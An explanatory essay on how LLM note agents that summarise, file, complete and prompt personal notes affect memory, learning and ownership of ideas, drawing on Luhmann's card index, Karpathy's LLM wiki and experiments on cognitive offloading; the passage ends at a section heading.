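# How AI co-authorship of personal notes shapes whose thinking it is

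## What happens when an AI agent helps write someone's notes?

Personal notes are texts people write for their own use, such as a journal, quotations from a book, or a page of reasons for and against moving house. Their owner used to write nearly all of them. Now AI systems called note agents can also write in a person's notes, reorganise them, or ask the person questions based on them. Most run on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from a vast amount of text how to continue and rework text. A note agent may take notes in a meeting, summarise a month of jottings in a page, or point out that two entries disagree. It changes the person's store, which is all the notes they keep, whoever wrote them. How far the thinking in that store still belongs to its owner depends partly on the agent and partly on what purpose notes served before agents were involved.

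### What notes do for the person who writes them

Psychologists have studied students' lecture notes more closely than any kind of private notes. Flanigan, Wheeler and colleagues (2024), in *Typed Versus Handwritten Lecture Notes and College Student Achievement*, distinguish two functions of note-taking. Encoding is the learning that happens while the student takes notes, and external storage is the later use of those notes for review. Encoding takes effort because the student has to pick out what matters, understand it, shorten or reword it, and record it while the lecturer keeps talking. *Note-taking fosters distance video learning* describes these steps and stresses that they involve more than transcription.

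Flanigan and colleagues report that students who take notes and review them tend to do better than students who take notes and never look at them again, and they conclude that the main benefit comes from the review. A note agent can supply notes to review without any effort from the student, but the comparison doesn't show how well students do with good notes that somebody else wrote. Both groups had written their own notes, so the reviewers had processed the material while writing as well as having notes to review. It is also unclear which part of the effort of taking notes helps. *Snap & Write* reports that paraphrased notes tend to lead to better test scores than verbatim ones, while Flanigan and colleagues cite a study that found no link between paraphrasing and scores.

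Lecture notes are also based on a lecture, whereas much private writing has no such original. Someone writing about whether to leave a job is trying to arrive at a view by testing half-formed versions of it on the page. Exam scores do not measure this third use.

The best-known testimony that thinking depends on writing comes from *Communications with Zettelkastens*, a 1981 essay by the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann about his own card index. He argues that sophisticated thinking depends on drawing distinctions and keeping to them, and that a thinker has to record those distinctions if later work is to cohere with earlier work. He therefore writes that "without writing, you cannot think", though he immediately limits the claim to sophisticated, scientific thinking. Since scholars have to write anyway, he continues, they may as well build their notes into a system they can communicate with.

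Luhmann wrote his notes on paper slips and gave each one a fixed number instead of filing it under a topic. He put a further thought about slip 57/12 on slip 57/12a, just behind it, and a thought about that one on 57/12a1. On each slip he noted the numbers of related slips, and he kept a keyword index because there was no table of contents. After some years, he began to find more in the drawers than he was looking for. For instance, the references would lead from the question of why museums are empty while Monet and Picasso exhibitions are overcrowded to a heading about the preference for things available only for a limited time. Luhmann called the box a communication partner because it could surprise him, and he held that communication requires each side to be able to surprise the other.

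This is the report of one unusually productive man. He wrote every slip and cross-reference himself, so he was surprised by his own earlier reading, seen from an unexpected angle. A note agent can surprise its user with far less effort, but much of what it adds comes from a model trained on other people's writing.

The modest version of the idea that writing forms thought is that paper holds what short-term memory cannot. Dix, in *Externalisation*, gives the example of adding a nine-digit number to a ten-digit one, for which most people reach for a pencil. *The Mind on Paper*, which its author introduces on the Cambridge Blog, adds that literacy lets people inspect their unspoken knowledge of their language. The strong version is that writing is itself part of thinking. Overstreet (2022) takes this view in *Writing as Extended Mind*, drawing on the extended mind thesis, which holds that things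 outside the body, such as a notebook, can be parts of a person's mind.

Notes may mainly relieve memory, which is a form of cognitive offloading (using an external aid to reduce the mental work of a task). If so, an agent's list may serve about as well as one's own. But if writing notes is part of the thinking, a person who lets the agent write them has skipped some of that thinking, however good the notes are.

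### Five operations on one set of notes

Take an invented case. Ana's town may close its main street to cars, and over three months she keeps notes to find out what she thinks about it. One Saturday she writes:

> Street shut for the market till 2. Packed. But Rosa says the bakery took less than on a normal Saturday, her regulars drive in from the villages. Closure, or the rain?? Dad couldn't have done the walk from the car park. I want this to work. Not sure wanting it is a reason.

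She asks her agent for a shorter version and gets this:

> Footfall is high during the market-day closure. A local business reports lower sales because it has lost customers who arrive by car. There are accessibility concerns for older residents. Ana supports the closure.

The summary omits the rain and uses "due to" where Ana left the cause open. It turns her father into a category of resident, and it presents her last two sentences, in which she caught herself wishing, as a position. It contains no glaring errors, and a busy reader would call it fair.

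A note agent can carry out five operations, including summarising and transcribing, which means turning speech or handwriting into text. After a council meeting, Ana tells her phone "I'm, I don't know, for it? Mostly?", and the agent writes "I'm mostly for it", leaving out her hesitations. In *Claude meets Obsidian*, the newsletter engineeringagency advises people who dictate their notes to keep every "if", "but" and "um", because hesitations show what the speaker is unsure of.

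By the sixth week Ana has forty entries and lets the agent organise them, which means sorting, tagging and linking. It makes three folders: Trade, Traffic and Access. It puts the Saturday entry in Trade because most of it is about the bakery, so anyone who opens Access will not find the part about Ana's father. The agent can also complete a sentence by proposing the next words. Ana types "The real trouble with closing it is" and the agent offers "the loss of passing trade for small shops", which she accepts with one keystroke. Without the suggestion, she might have written about the walk from the car park. Finally, the agent can prompt her by asking a question or suggesting a line of inquiry. When it asks "Have you considered closing the street only at weekends?", Ana has not, and she writes almost entirely about that idea for the next fortnight.

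Real tools combine these operations to different degrees. *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (2025) describes NoteCopilot, a research system for students that has three settings. The lightest shows a running transcript. The middle one summarises, on request, what the lecturer has just covered or is about to cover. The heaviest delivers a block of structured notes every minute or two without being asked. *NoteBar* (Wisoff, Tang and Fang, 2025) presents a tool that specialises in organising. It automatically files a user's notes into several categories using a description of the user's persona, so where a note is filed can depend on how the software describes its writer. The paper also introduces a collection of 3,173 notes, built around the sixteen Myers-Briggs personality types, for research on such tools.

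### The LLM wiki

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, published a short plan for handing almost a whole store of notes to an agent. *LLM Wiki* (Karpathy, 2026) starts from a complaint about retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the usual way of asking an LLM about one's documents. A RAG system fetches relevant passages when a question arrives, composes an answer and keeps nothing, so if a question draws on five documents, the system has to find and join the pieces afresh every time. Under Karpathy's plan, the agent joins the pieces once, writes the result as a set of linked pages, and keeps the pages current.

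The store has three layers. The bottom layer holds the raw sources, such as articles, papers and data files, which the agent reads but never alters. The second is the wiki, a folder of plain text files with summaries, pages on people and concepts, comparisons and an overview. "You read it; the LLM writes it," Karpathy writes. The third is a rules file, which he calls the schema, that describes how the wiki is laid out and what steps the agent should follow. The owner and the agent revise it together as they learn what works.

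The work then cycles through ingesting, querying and checking. Suppose Ana adopts the plan and drops the council's traffic survey into the raw folder. To ingest it, the agent reads the survey, discusses the main points with her, writes a summary page, updates the index, revises every page the survey affects, and adds a dated line to a log. Karpathy estimates that one source may affect ten to fifteen pages. When Ana later asks what is known about trade on closure days, the agent consults the index, reads the relevant pages and answers with citations. She can file a good answer in the wiki as a new page. Occasionally she has the agent check the wiki for contradictions, outdated claims, missing links and gaps. Karpathy calls this step linting, after the programmers' word for automatic error-checking, and he notes that the agent is also good at suggesting new questions.

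He argues that people abandon their wikis because upkeep grows faster than the benefit, and that the tedious part is "the bookkeeping", not the reading or thinking. In his division of labour, the human chooses sources, directs the analysis, asks good questions and considers what it all means, and the agent does the rest. Nous Research has since published *Karpathy's LLM Wiki*, a ready-made set of instructions for agents that opens with the same division.

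Luhmann held that one part of the bookkeeping, deciding where a slip belonged and which others it related to, enriched the content of the note. If he was right, Karpathy's agent takes over some of the thinking along with the filing. But that benefit is lost if people give up the method after a month, as most do. Karpathy himself prefers to add sources one at a time, read the summaries and tell the agent what to emphasise, though his plan also allows users to load many sources at once with less supervision.

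Programmers who commented on Karpathy's text raised a different worry. One asked how to keep nuance from disappearing as the agent repeatedly rewrites a page, and how to keep the model's inventions from being accepted as fact. Another had built a safeguard that halts the process when a new source flatly contradicts an existing page, until he resolves the conflict by hand. That would catch two incompatible sales figures, but not the loss of Ana's question about the rain, which contradicts nothing. Her Saturday note would survive word for word among the raw sources, but the page she reads from day to day would be the agent's.

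Some users therefore keep their own notes separate from the model's. VentureBeat's *Karpathy shares LLM knowledge base architecture that bypasses RAG* reports that Steph Ango recommended keeping a clean personal collection and a separate messy one for agents, and moving only the useful results into the personal one. Ango co-created Obsidian, the note application in which Karpathy browses his wiki. A commenter under Karpathy's text keeps a personal section for their own thoughts and marks the questions they put to the model there, so they can tell later which text is theirs and which is the model's. Another commenter, engineeringagency, thinks the wiki is excellent for research projects but a poor fit for a personal thinking tool, because people can't outsource their own experience. Karpathy's own list of uses, however, begins with goals, health, psychology and journal entries.

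The technology journalist Casey Newton describes using such a wiki in *An LLM wiki changed how I work*. He asked Anthropic's model Claude for a prompt that would set one up, then fed in everything his newsletter, Platformer, had published since 2020. Each morning he saves a selection of news stories, and a script sorts them into the wiki. After just over a month it had more than 1,440 pages, including one on Meta of over 12,000 words. It helped most with a complicated security breach whose details emerged over weeks. Before writing or going on a podcast, he would reread the page and check the original sources to make sure that nothing he was about to say was made up. The wiki needed steady repairs, its pages grew too long, and its prose was so compressed that he had a second model rewrite much of the system.

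Newton calls it easily the most useful thing he tried that year, but he is an enthusiast describing his first weeks with it, and he discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. His wiki holds news, while he writes his daily journal himself in another application, so his case is much more relevant to storing information than to working out views. He used to choose which ideas to track and make pages for them by hand, with titles such as "AI could create massive job loss", but he fell behind. The wiki now makes most of those choices, producing its own concept pages every day, and he pitched a podcast segment after noticing one called "AI and Congress".

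### What note products do by default

Few people will build a wiki from scripts, and commercial products come with decisions already made. In Google's video-call service, the user has to turn on the note-taker. It then writes notes with a summary and, according to Google's *New ways to customize AI generated meeting notes* (2026), a section for decisions. The user can choose which sections appear. Granola's *AI-enhanced notes* explains that its meeting-notes application generates an "enhanced" version after a call without a further request, using the transcript, the calendar entry and whatever the user typed. The user's own notes remain available through a menu icon. In the enhanced version, the user's material appears in black and the additions in grey, and a magnifying glass beside each line links to its source. Granola's *Editing your enhanced notes* says the tracing tools are there because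 LLMs "aren't always reliable".

Agents that can work across all of someone's notes differ in when they need permission to edit. The agent in Notion, a workspace application, can edit anything its user can. It follows instructions the user writes and also builds up "memories" of the user's role, priorities and collaborators. Collab365's *Notion agents can now work inside your pages and wait for approval* (2026) reports that the agent used to apply changes immediately, but users can now ask it to propose changes and then accept or reject each one. Obsidian's *Vault Operator*, a plug-in, requires approval by default, though users can waive it for particular kinds of change, and they can undo everything with one click. Approval is weak evidence that the user considered a change, however, since people can approve edits without reading them.

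### Three questions about whose thinking it is

At the end of the three months, Ana tells a council meeting that a weekend closure would shift trade to other days without destroying it. The sentence comes from a page her agent wrote. Is it her thinking? That question combines at least three others, which can have different answers.

Whose thinking a note contains can depend on who wrote the words or who holds the belief. Here the agent wrote the words, and a good log would prove it. But if Ana accepts the claim and would vote based on it, she believes it, much as people hold beliefs whose wording they took from a newspaper. A note can also attribute a belief to her that she doesn't hold. "Ana supports the closure" was in her notes for weeks when she had not made up her mind.

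The remaining question is who deserves credit or blame. If the claim about trade is false, the shopkeepers will blame Ana, with some justification, because she asserted it in public and could have checked the survey first. Newton habitually goes back to the sources before he speaks, as someone would who expects to answer for sentences he did not write. Credit is harder to assign. Ana cannot claim to have thought of the weekend idea, since it came from the agent's prompt, but if she then spent two Saturdays counting customers with Rosa to see whether it would work, she deserves credit for that work.

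Showing Ana's text in black and the AI's in grey, as Granola does, would show only who wrote each line. A grey line still states Ana's belief if she has checked it and would defend it, and a black line may be something she typed because Rosa said it.

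## Does a person understand less when an agent takes the notes?

A student whose agent takes the notes can review them but skips the work of encoding the material in memory. Experimenters have started to measure how this affects learning, nearly always with students and set material. They build on two older findings: people remember less of what they expect to be able to look up, and more of what they have produced themselves.

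### Why people offload, and what it costs them

Cognitive offloading includes much more than keeping notes. In *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert count both tilting one's head at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder as offloading. Some offloading is unavoidable. They point out in Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower* that a person may be able to remember seven numbers but probably not 47. But people also offload things they could have remembered. Risko and Gilbert argue that people do this when they believe the aid is more efficient than their own memory, and that this belief is often wrong.

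People's confidence in their memory seems to drive much of their choice about whether to offload remembering to a tool. *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading* describes an experiment in which two groups had to remember to do things later, and only one was taught how to set reminders. The other group worked out its own way to set them but used it less. In both groups, people set more reminders when they had less confidence in their memory. Hu, Luo and Fleming (2019), in *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, let people save word pairs on a computer and found that they saved the hardest ones. But *Individual Differences in Prospective and Retrospective Memory Offloading* (2024) reports that people who underrated their memory did not offload more than others. When an agent writes up every call automatically, as Granola's does, the user may never make the choice.

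The harm to learning starts before anyone looks anything up. *The effect of learning strategies on offloading decisions in response recall* summarises work by Kelly and Risko, who found that people spent more time studying a list when they expected to need to recall it without help. In the related and better-known Google effect, people remember where a fact is instead of the fact itself. Dupre and Ball (2026), in *Let it go*, distinguish duplicative offloading, in which people also keep the stored information in their heads, from substitutive offloading, in which they rely on the external store alone.

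Dupre and Ball tested which of these happens by having 320 students learn word pairs such as DUNE and MANOR. Later, during a dull task of telling words from non-words, the students had to press the space bar when DUNE appeared and type MANOR. In the first round, the promised reminders always came. In the second, some students were told that reminders were certain but got none. They responded correctly to 15% of the targets, compared with 29% for students who had never been promised reminders. When the experimenters checked during the wait, the students expecting reminders were thinking about the pairs 13% of the time, compared with 36% for those never promised any.

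The memories that remain may also be vaguer. *Offloading Information to an External Store* reports that people who expected to keep their written lists recalled fewer of the words on them, and more often falsely recalled a related word that wasn't on them. The researchers suggest that offloading affects memory for the gist differently from memory for the exact wording. If that holds for longer texts, someone who relies on an agent's notes could remember the general idea fairly well but get some details wrong.

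People who use an aid can still remember the material. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* describes experiments in which people copied patterns too large to hold in mind, then took an unexpected memory test. With more offloading, people copied faster but remembered less. According to the summary of that work in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), the memory loss almost disappeared when people had to offload but knew the test was coming. Much of the loss therefore comes from not trying to remember. Most people who let an agent write up a meeting expect no test, but Newton has something like one because he rereads his wiki's pages before going on a podcast.

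### The advantage of producing it yourself

The second finding is the generation effect, in which people remember items better when they produce them than when they only read them. *Using Self-Generated Cues to Facilitate Recall* describes the classic experiments, in which one person fills in the gaps in "fruit: a p _ l _" and another reads the complete word. The first person is more likely to remember "apple" later. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies that found an average benefit of 0.40 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). The benefit also grows with the delay before the test, according to *Generation and the subjective feeling of “aha!” are independently related to learning*.

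The evidence that the benefit comes from effort is weak. *Investigating a mental effort explanation of the generation effect using pupillometry* cites a newer meta-analysis in which harder tasks gave no larger benefit than easy ones. Meaning seems to matter more. *From Thought to Senses* reports that the effect appears with words and numbers but not with nonsense strings, and that mechanical tasks such as swapping letters around help little or not at all. A user may therefore lose very little when an agent does the typing, but could lose more when it supplies the wording.

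When Ana accepts "the loss of passing trade for small shops" as the end of her sentence, the generation effect predicts that she will remember it less well than an ending of her own. The effect is about twice as large when the same people produce some items and read others as when one group produces and another reads. One explanation is that people pay more attention to the items they have to produce and neglect the rest. If so, writing half a page herself could lead Ana to neglect the agent's half and remember it less well. Applying experiments on single words to a page of notes is a large extrapolation, though, and nobody has tested it on a private journal.

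### Three levels of help in a lecture

*More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* tests something much closer to a note agent. Xinyue Chen and colleagues at the University of Michigan recruited 30 students who said they found note-taking hard. Each student watched three lecture videos of about nine minutes, with no replays, and used a different setting of NoteCopilot for each. One setting provided a running transcript, another provided short summaries about every 15 seconds, and the third provided finished notes. Students could drag any of this text into their own document, edit it, or ignore it. After each video, they had a minute to tidy their notes. They then answered five questions without the notes and revised their answers with them.

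| Help given | Average score without notes | Average score after revising with notes | Share of inserted AI passages that students edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running transcript | about 11.9 | about 13.3 | 26% |
| Short summaries | 13.9 | 15.3 | 40% |
| Finished notes | 10.3 | 12.1 | 8% |

Students scored higher on both tests with short summaries than with either alternative. They inserted roughly as many points from the finished notes as from the short summaries, but edited almost none of the points from the finished notes. One student admitted to "zoning out".

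The scores after revision are more surprising. Research on lecture notes had left open whether good notes by someone else can replace one's own for review. Here the students with the AI's notes still did worst, even though the researchers had checked the notes for accuracy and the students had them on screen. Chen and colleagues suggest that people who haven't sorted the material themselves must work out what the notes mean before they can use them. One student had counted on the notes but "couldn't remember where it is". However, five minutes is a short time to learn where things are in an unfamiliar document, and someone who came back to it every week might catch up.

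The experiment had no condition without AI. Chen and colleagues reasoned that students could always ignore the help, and many did: 19 wrote all their own notes when given the transcript, and 10 did so when given finished notes. The transcript condition was therefore the closest to unaided note-taking, and students did better with short summaries than with the transcript, so the results don't support banning the agent. It is also unclear why finished notes led to worse results. Students can check a summary that arrives after 15 seconds against a sentence they still remember, but by the time notes covering two minutes appear, the lecturer has moved on. This delay could explain part of the difference, along with the amount of help. And since a third of the students ignored the finished notes, the low average doesn't come only from students who relied on them.

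### Notes, a chatbot, or both

Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, ran a larger experiment in schools, with reading in place of lectures. They recruited 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 from seven English schools and analysed the results of 344. Each pupil studied two short history passages, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban missile crisis, for 10 to 15 minutes each. All of them studied one passage with a chatbot and without taking notes. For the other passage, one group took notes without the chatbot and the other took notes with it. Three days later, the pupils took a test that nobody had told them to expect.

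Pupils did clearly better when they took notes without the chatbot than when they used the chatbot alone. They averaged 10.8 points out of 20 on factual questions, against 8.8, and 4.9 out of 12 on comprehension questions, which required inferences, against 4.0. The effect sizes (Cohen's d, the difference measured in standard deviations) were 0.44 for facts, 0.38 for comprehension and 0.21 for free recall, in which pupils wrote down whatever they could remember. Taking notes with the chatbot helped much less. Compared with using the chatbot alone, the effect sizes were 0.13 for facts and 0.14 for comprehension, and free recall did not improve.

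Copying probably explains some of that. For about a quarter of the pupils who had both tools, more than 70% of the three-word sequences in their notes matched the chatbot's output, and one pupil in six had copied almost everything. Time explains less. Pupils spent about a minute longer when they took notes, but Kreijkes and colleagues found that time on the task did not predict scores.

Because no group simply read the passages, the experiment can't show that the chatbot did any harm. It may have helped, but less than notes did. The test covered only the passages, but pupils also asked the chatbot about much else, such as Nelson Mandela's life story or why America feared communism, so some may have learned things that the study didn't measure. The model, GPT-3.5, was already old when the study took place in 2024. A current one would explain apartheid better, but a pupil who pasted in its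 explanation would still have skipped the writing.

### What is left after weeks

*ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (Barcaui, 2025) tested retention after 45 days, which is closer than three days to how long people keep a notebook. In the experiment, 120 business students in Brazil had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in AI. Half could use ChatGPT as they liked, and half were told to use no AI. On the surprise multiple-choice test, the ChatGPT group got 57.5% right and the other group got 68.5%, an effect size of 0.68.

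The ChatGPT group had also studied less, 3.2 hours against 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap in test scores fell from 1.1 points to 0.65 on a ten-point scale. A good part of the loss therefore seems to come from stopping sooner, which ChatGPT makes easy. The exact figure is uncertain because only 85 of the 120 students took the test, and nobody checked whether the other group had really avoided AI. The test also covered all the topics, though each student had prepared only one.

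Barcaui also argues that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, but the evidence doesn't establish this. There was no test at the start, so the published forgetting curves are based on the assumption that everyone began at 100%. The ChatGPT group could equally well have learned less to begin with. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) supports this second reading. Programming students who had AI help scored higher on the assignment than those who didn't, 89% against 69%, but recalled less of the material straight afterwards, 41% against 53%. The gap had hardly changed two days later, when the figures were 39% and 52%.

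Not every trial finds a loss. In *Does the Use of Generative AI Undermine Learning*, researchers at Komazawa University in Tokyo ran two experiments and tested students without AI two weeks after each. Among 50 students who wrote essays, those who had used an LLM scored 6.50 on the later test and those who had not scored 6.23, which is practically no difference. Among 65 other students who learned to write references, the LLM users scored far lower, at 5.98 against 7.54, an effect size of 1.30. The researchers suggest that the strict rules of reference formats make the task more burdensome, which tempts students to offload it.

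A simpler explanation is that the two tests measured different things. Undergraduates have been writing essays for years, and one session with or without an LLM is unlikely to change how well they do it. But reference formatting is a small set of rules that a student could learn, or fail to learn, that day. With only 50 students, the essay experiment could also have missed a moderate effect, since its margin of error runs from a 1.6-point benefit to a 1.1-point loss.

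Much of the remaining disagreement depends on what the AI notes are compared with. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which people who watched a video with AI-generated summaries did better on an immediate test than people with no summary. That is compatible with Kreijkes's results, since a summary can be better than nothing and still be worse than one's own notes. *Examining the efficacy of AI-assisted note-taking in enhancing lecture comprehension* is harder to reconcile with those results. It followed 70 first-year students on an English course in China and found larger gains with AI notes than with conventional ones. Part of the task was to write a summary, so those gains would show learning only if the students sat the tests without the tool.

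### The help people prefer

People tend to like the help that does most for them, whether or not they learn from it. Chen and colleagues report that their students favoured the finished notes, which were easy to use and looked complete. The ratings only partly support this, because students rated finished notes significantly higher than the transcript for quality, enjoyment and willingness to use them again, but not significantly higher than the short summaries. Still, the setting with the worst scores was rated at least as highly as the one with the best.

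Of the pupils in the English schools who had tried both the chatbot and note-taking, 42% preferred the chatbot and 27% preferred taking notes. Among those who had used the chatbot with and without notes, half preferred the combination and 16% preferred the chatbot alone. The pupils who preferred the chatbot alone most often said it was because the chatbot did the work for them.

This preference can be reasonable. Someone who wants a record of a meeting but doesn't care about remembering it is right to choose the finished notes, and a student may reasonably value two and a half free hours above eleven percentage points. But the pupils were wrong to rate the chatbot as more helpful than notes for understanding and learning the text, because it was less helpful. Kreijkes and colleagues suggest that people have limited insight into what helps them learn and undervalue "desirable difficulties",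 psychologists' term for obstacles that slow learning at first but improve memory later.

Much simpler aids produce the same bias. According to *Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses*, people generally use reminders more than is optimal, and they choose better when someone stresses what they lose by using them. User satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether people who use note products understand their notes. A company that asked Chen's students which version they wanted would have had little reason to drop the finished notes. Some designers deliberately require more effort from users, which goes against what users ask for.

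### From set texts to unsettled views

In nearly all of these experiments, someone other than the note-taker had decided what there was to learn. The same is true of some of Ana's notes, such as those on the council's traffic survey, so the school and lecture results apply to them fairly directly. If her agent summarises the survey and she only skims the summary, she will probably know the survey less well than if she had taken her own notes.

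The experiments fit Ana's Saturday entry less well. She had stood in the street, talked to Rosa and written down her doubts before the agent touched anything, so its summary could not take away the thinking she had already done. She could still lose something later if she rereads the summary and it leaves out the rain. The experiments fit better when the agent writes first, for example if Ana asks it for the arguments for and against closure before she has written anything. Picking out what matters in a lecture is a way to learn the content, but for Ana it is most of the content, because deciding how much her father's walk should count against the market crowds is a large part of deciding what she thinks. She probably loses something by skipping this step, but an effect size from a test on the Cuban missile crisis doesn't measure how much.

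Little evidence comes from tasks close to this kind of thinking. The Tokyo essay experiment scored the essays but did not test whether students could still defend their arguments. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a survey by Lee and colleagues of 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 real uses of generative AI. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. The survey does cover people's own work, but it relies on self-reports, and people may trust the AI most on tasks that need little thought anyway.

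Defenders of offloading reasonably reply that effort saved on one task can go into a harder one. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' skills instead of eroding them. It also notes that Plato made the same complaint about writing. Laboratory evidence also supports offloading. Storm and Stone found in 2015 that saving one list of words on a computer made it easier to learn the next. In Dupre and Ball's experiment, students who trusted their reminders were thinking about the task in front of them 78% of the time, compared with 54% for those without reminders.

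Whether the reply covers note agents depends on what the person hands over. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) separates offloading, where someone delegates a narrow task and keeps control of the reasoning, from what Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender", where someone adopts the AI's answer as their own with hardly any checking. A pupil who uses a calculator for long division still decides what to divide. Chen's short summaries similarly saved students typing but left them to choose and arrange. The distinction also fits a study by Shen and Tamkin, cited in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, in which programmers who learned a new library with AI help did worse on a later quiz, especially if they had let the AI write the code. Having an agent transcribe is usually offloading. Asking it for the arguments on both sides can be either offloading or surrender,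 depending on whether Ana has tried to list them first.

The reply also depends on people putting the effort they save into learning. In theory, the programming students had more capacity to spare for learning, but they recalled less. Barcaui's students saved time and stopped earlier. But they were preparing a talk on a topic they had not chosen. Ana wants to know what to think about her own street, so she has more reason to spend the saved time learning. If an agent filed her forty entries, she could spend a Saturday counting customers outside the bakery, and she would learn more from that than from the filing.

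## What must a person know about an agent that remembers for them?

If Ana's agent files her notes, she no longer has to remember everything in them. She still has to remember that she wrote something about her father's walk from the car park, or she won't know to ask for it. Psychologists have studied this sort of knowledge since the 1980s, at first in couples who share the work of remembering.

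### How couples remember together

The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed the theory of transactive memory with Giuliano and Hertel in 1985 and developed it further in 1987. A transactive memory is a shared memory in which each partner holds part of the information and knows what the other holds. *The Internet Has Become the External Hard Drive for Our Memories*, an article by Wegner and Adrian Ward in Scientific American, gives the example of a couple invited to a birthday party. One of them works out whether to dress up and the other notes the time and place, without discussing it, because they have done this many times before. Without each other, the first might dress correctly but not know where to go, and the second might arrive on time in the wrong clothes.

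Wegner later compared such couples to computers linked in a network. Each person has a directory, which is their knowledge of who or what holds which information. People need one because, unlike some computers, they can't read from a common memory bank. Wegner distinguished three processes. Directory updating is learning who knows what. Information allocation is assigning a new item to someone, as the couple did with the dress code. Retrieval coordination is using the directory to plan how to find an item. Wegner, Raymond and Erber (1991), in *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships*, add that computers with separate memories can share them reliably only to the extent that each keeps an up-to-date record of what the others hold.

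People fill in their directories in several ways. With a stranger, they start from stereotypes about age and sex. Partners can agree on who does what, so whoever pays the bills becomes the one who knows about money. People also infer what someone knows from their interests (someone who likes the zoo may know about animals) and from their access to information. If one partner took the call about the party, or spoke to the host most recently, the other will assume that partner knows more about the party.

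To test whether couples have such a system, Wegner and colleagues recruited 59 dating couples at a university in Texas. Each person studied 64 sentences on topics such as food, history and television, sitting either with their own partner or with a stranger from another couple. They expected to be tested as a pair, and the experimenters asked them not to talk. Real couples recalled 31.4 items between them and pairs of strangers 27.6. But when the experimenters told each person which topics to remember, the strangers recalled 30.1 and the real couples only 23.8. The couples probably did worse because the assigned topics interfered with a way of dividing the work that they already had.

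That second result is more convincing, because the couples' advantage without instructions is small and, as Wegner and colleagues concede, not particularly robust. The experiment also can't show how well one partner gets information out of the other, since everyone worked alone when writing down what they remembered and the experimenters then combined the lists. It only shows something about how partners divide their attention.

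Lewis and Herndon (2011) describe a transactive memory system as a shared division of mental labour for taking in, storing, retrieving and communicating information. Researchers look for three signs that one is working. Specialization means the partners hold different information, credibility means each trusts what the other supplies, and coordination means they can use it without much prompting or duplicated effort. Because trust can be misplaced, *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations* also considers accuracy, which is how correctly people judge each other's expertise.

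### The same steps with a note agent

Suppose Ana gives her agent the council's traffic survey and tells it to keep track of the figures while she concentrates on what people in the street tell her. This is a negotiated division, like a couple's agreement about the bills. She also has reason to think the agent holds more of the survey than she does, because it processes the whole survey and she reads two pages. Her directory gains an entry such as "Saturday traffic counts: ask the agent". Three weeks later, when Rosa says that hardly anyone drives through on a Saturday, Ana asks the agent for the count and gets it with a link to the page of the survey. She and the agent hold different information, the link gives her a reason to trust the number, and she needed to ask only one question to get it.

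With most note agents, however, nobody decides who will remember what. A couple has to settle who will remember the time of the party, whereas Granola's application writes up the whole call and Karpathy's agent reads every source its user adds. Wegner and Ward argue that people who hand over some information use part of the effort they save to learn more about the areas they are still responsible for. An agent that takes in everything leaves its user with no particular area to be responsible for, so Ana gets this benefit only if she decides for herself what to keep in her head. That should probably include her own reasons, since a councillor may ask for them when she has no time to search.

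### Do people treat a computer as a partner?

In 2011, Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Wegner ran four experiments to test whether people rely on computers as they rely on a partner. According to Columbia News' *Study Finds That Memory Works Differently in the Age of Google*, they concluded that people remember where to find something online better than they remember the thing itself. Later researchers have found some of these experiments more reliable than others.

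In the first experiment, students answered trivia questions and then took a Stroop task, in which they identified the colour of a word while ignoring its meaning. People are slower at this when the word relates to something on their mind. After hard questions, the students were slower with words such as "Google" and "Yahoo" than with brand names such as "Nike" and "Target". Sparrow and her colleagues took this to mean that not knowing an answer makes people think of the internet.

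The other experiments dealt with saving. In one, people typed 40 facts into a computer, for instance that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. Half believed the computer would save what they typed, and half believed it would erase it. Those who expected it to be saved remembered much less, even when the experimenters had asked them to remember. In another, people had to say whether the experimenters had altered the statements they had typed, and again those who expected erasure did best. In the last experiment, people were told which folder each fact had gone into, and they often remembered the folder better than the fact.

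The Stroop experiment is the one that failed to replicate. McGill Office for Science and Society's *Digital Amnesia Has Been Exaggerated* reports that an international team tried to repeat 21 experiments from *Science* and *Nature*, including Sparrow's, and in 2018 reported a similar result for only 62% of them. The team had been unable to reach Sparrow beforehand, and she replied that she had run the task slightly differently. Her word list was also dated, since she had run the tests in 2006 and included search engines such as AltaVista and Lycos. Two years after the 2018 report, a German team took her comments into account and still found no effect. Guido Hesselmann, who ran the second attempt, told *Nature* that Google effects are plausible but that researchers should apply a higher standard to them.

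The saving effect has fared better. In 2021, researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, found it, but only when people had first done a practice run and seen that the computer saved their work. Sparrow's participants had no practice run, so it is unclear why the later ones needed it. The condition makes sense, though, because people have little reason to stop remembering until they know that the computer will save the information. Dupre and Ball's students, who did so badly without reminders in the second round, had likewise received every promised reminder in the first. A 2010 driving-simulator study, described in Nature, also supports offloading in general. People who had driven a route with GPS were later as bad at finding it as people who had never driven it.

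None of these replications tested whether people remembered the folders, the result closest to Wegner's directory. That result also applies least well to a note agent, because the facts in Sparrow's study stayed in the folders where the computer had put them.

When the 2011 results appeared, The Psychologist objected that the saving experiments had not involved the internet, and that people might have remembered just as little after writing the facts in a notebook or telling them to a friend. This is a fair objection to headlines about Google, but it makes the experiments more relevant to personal notes, because every week Ana types things into a store and expects to find them there later. But she is writing about her own street, which she has more reason to remember than a fact about ostriches.

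### Feeling that one already knows it

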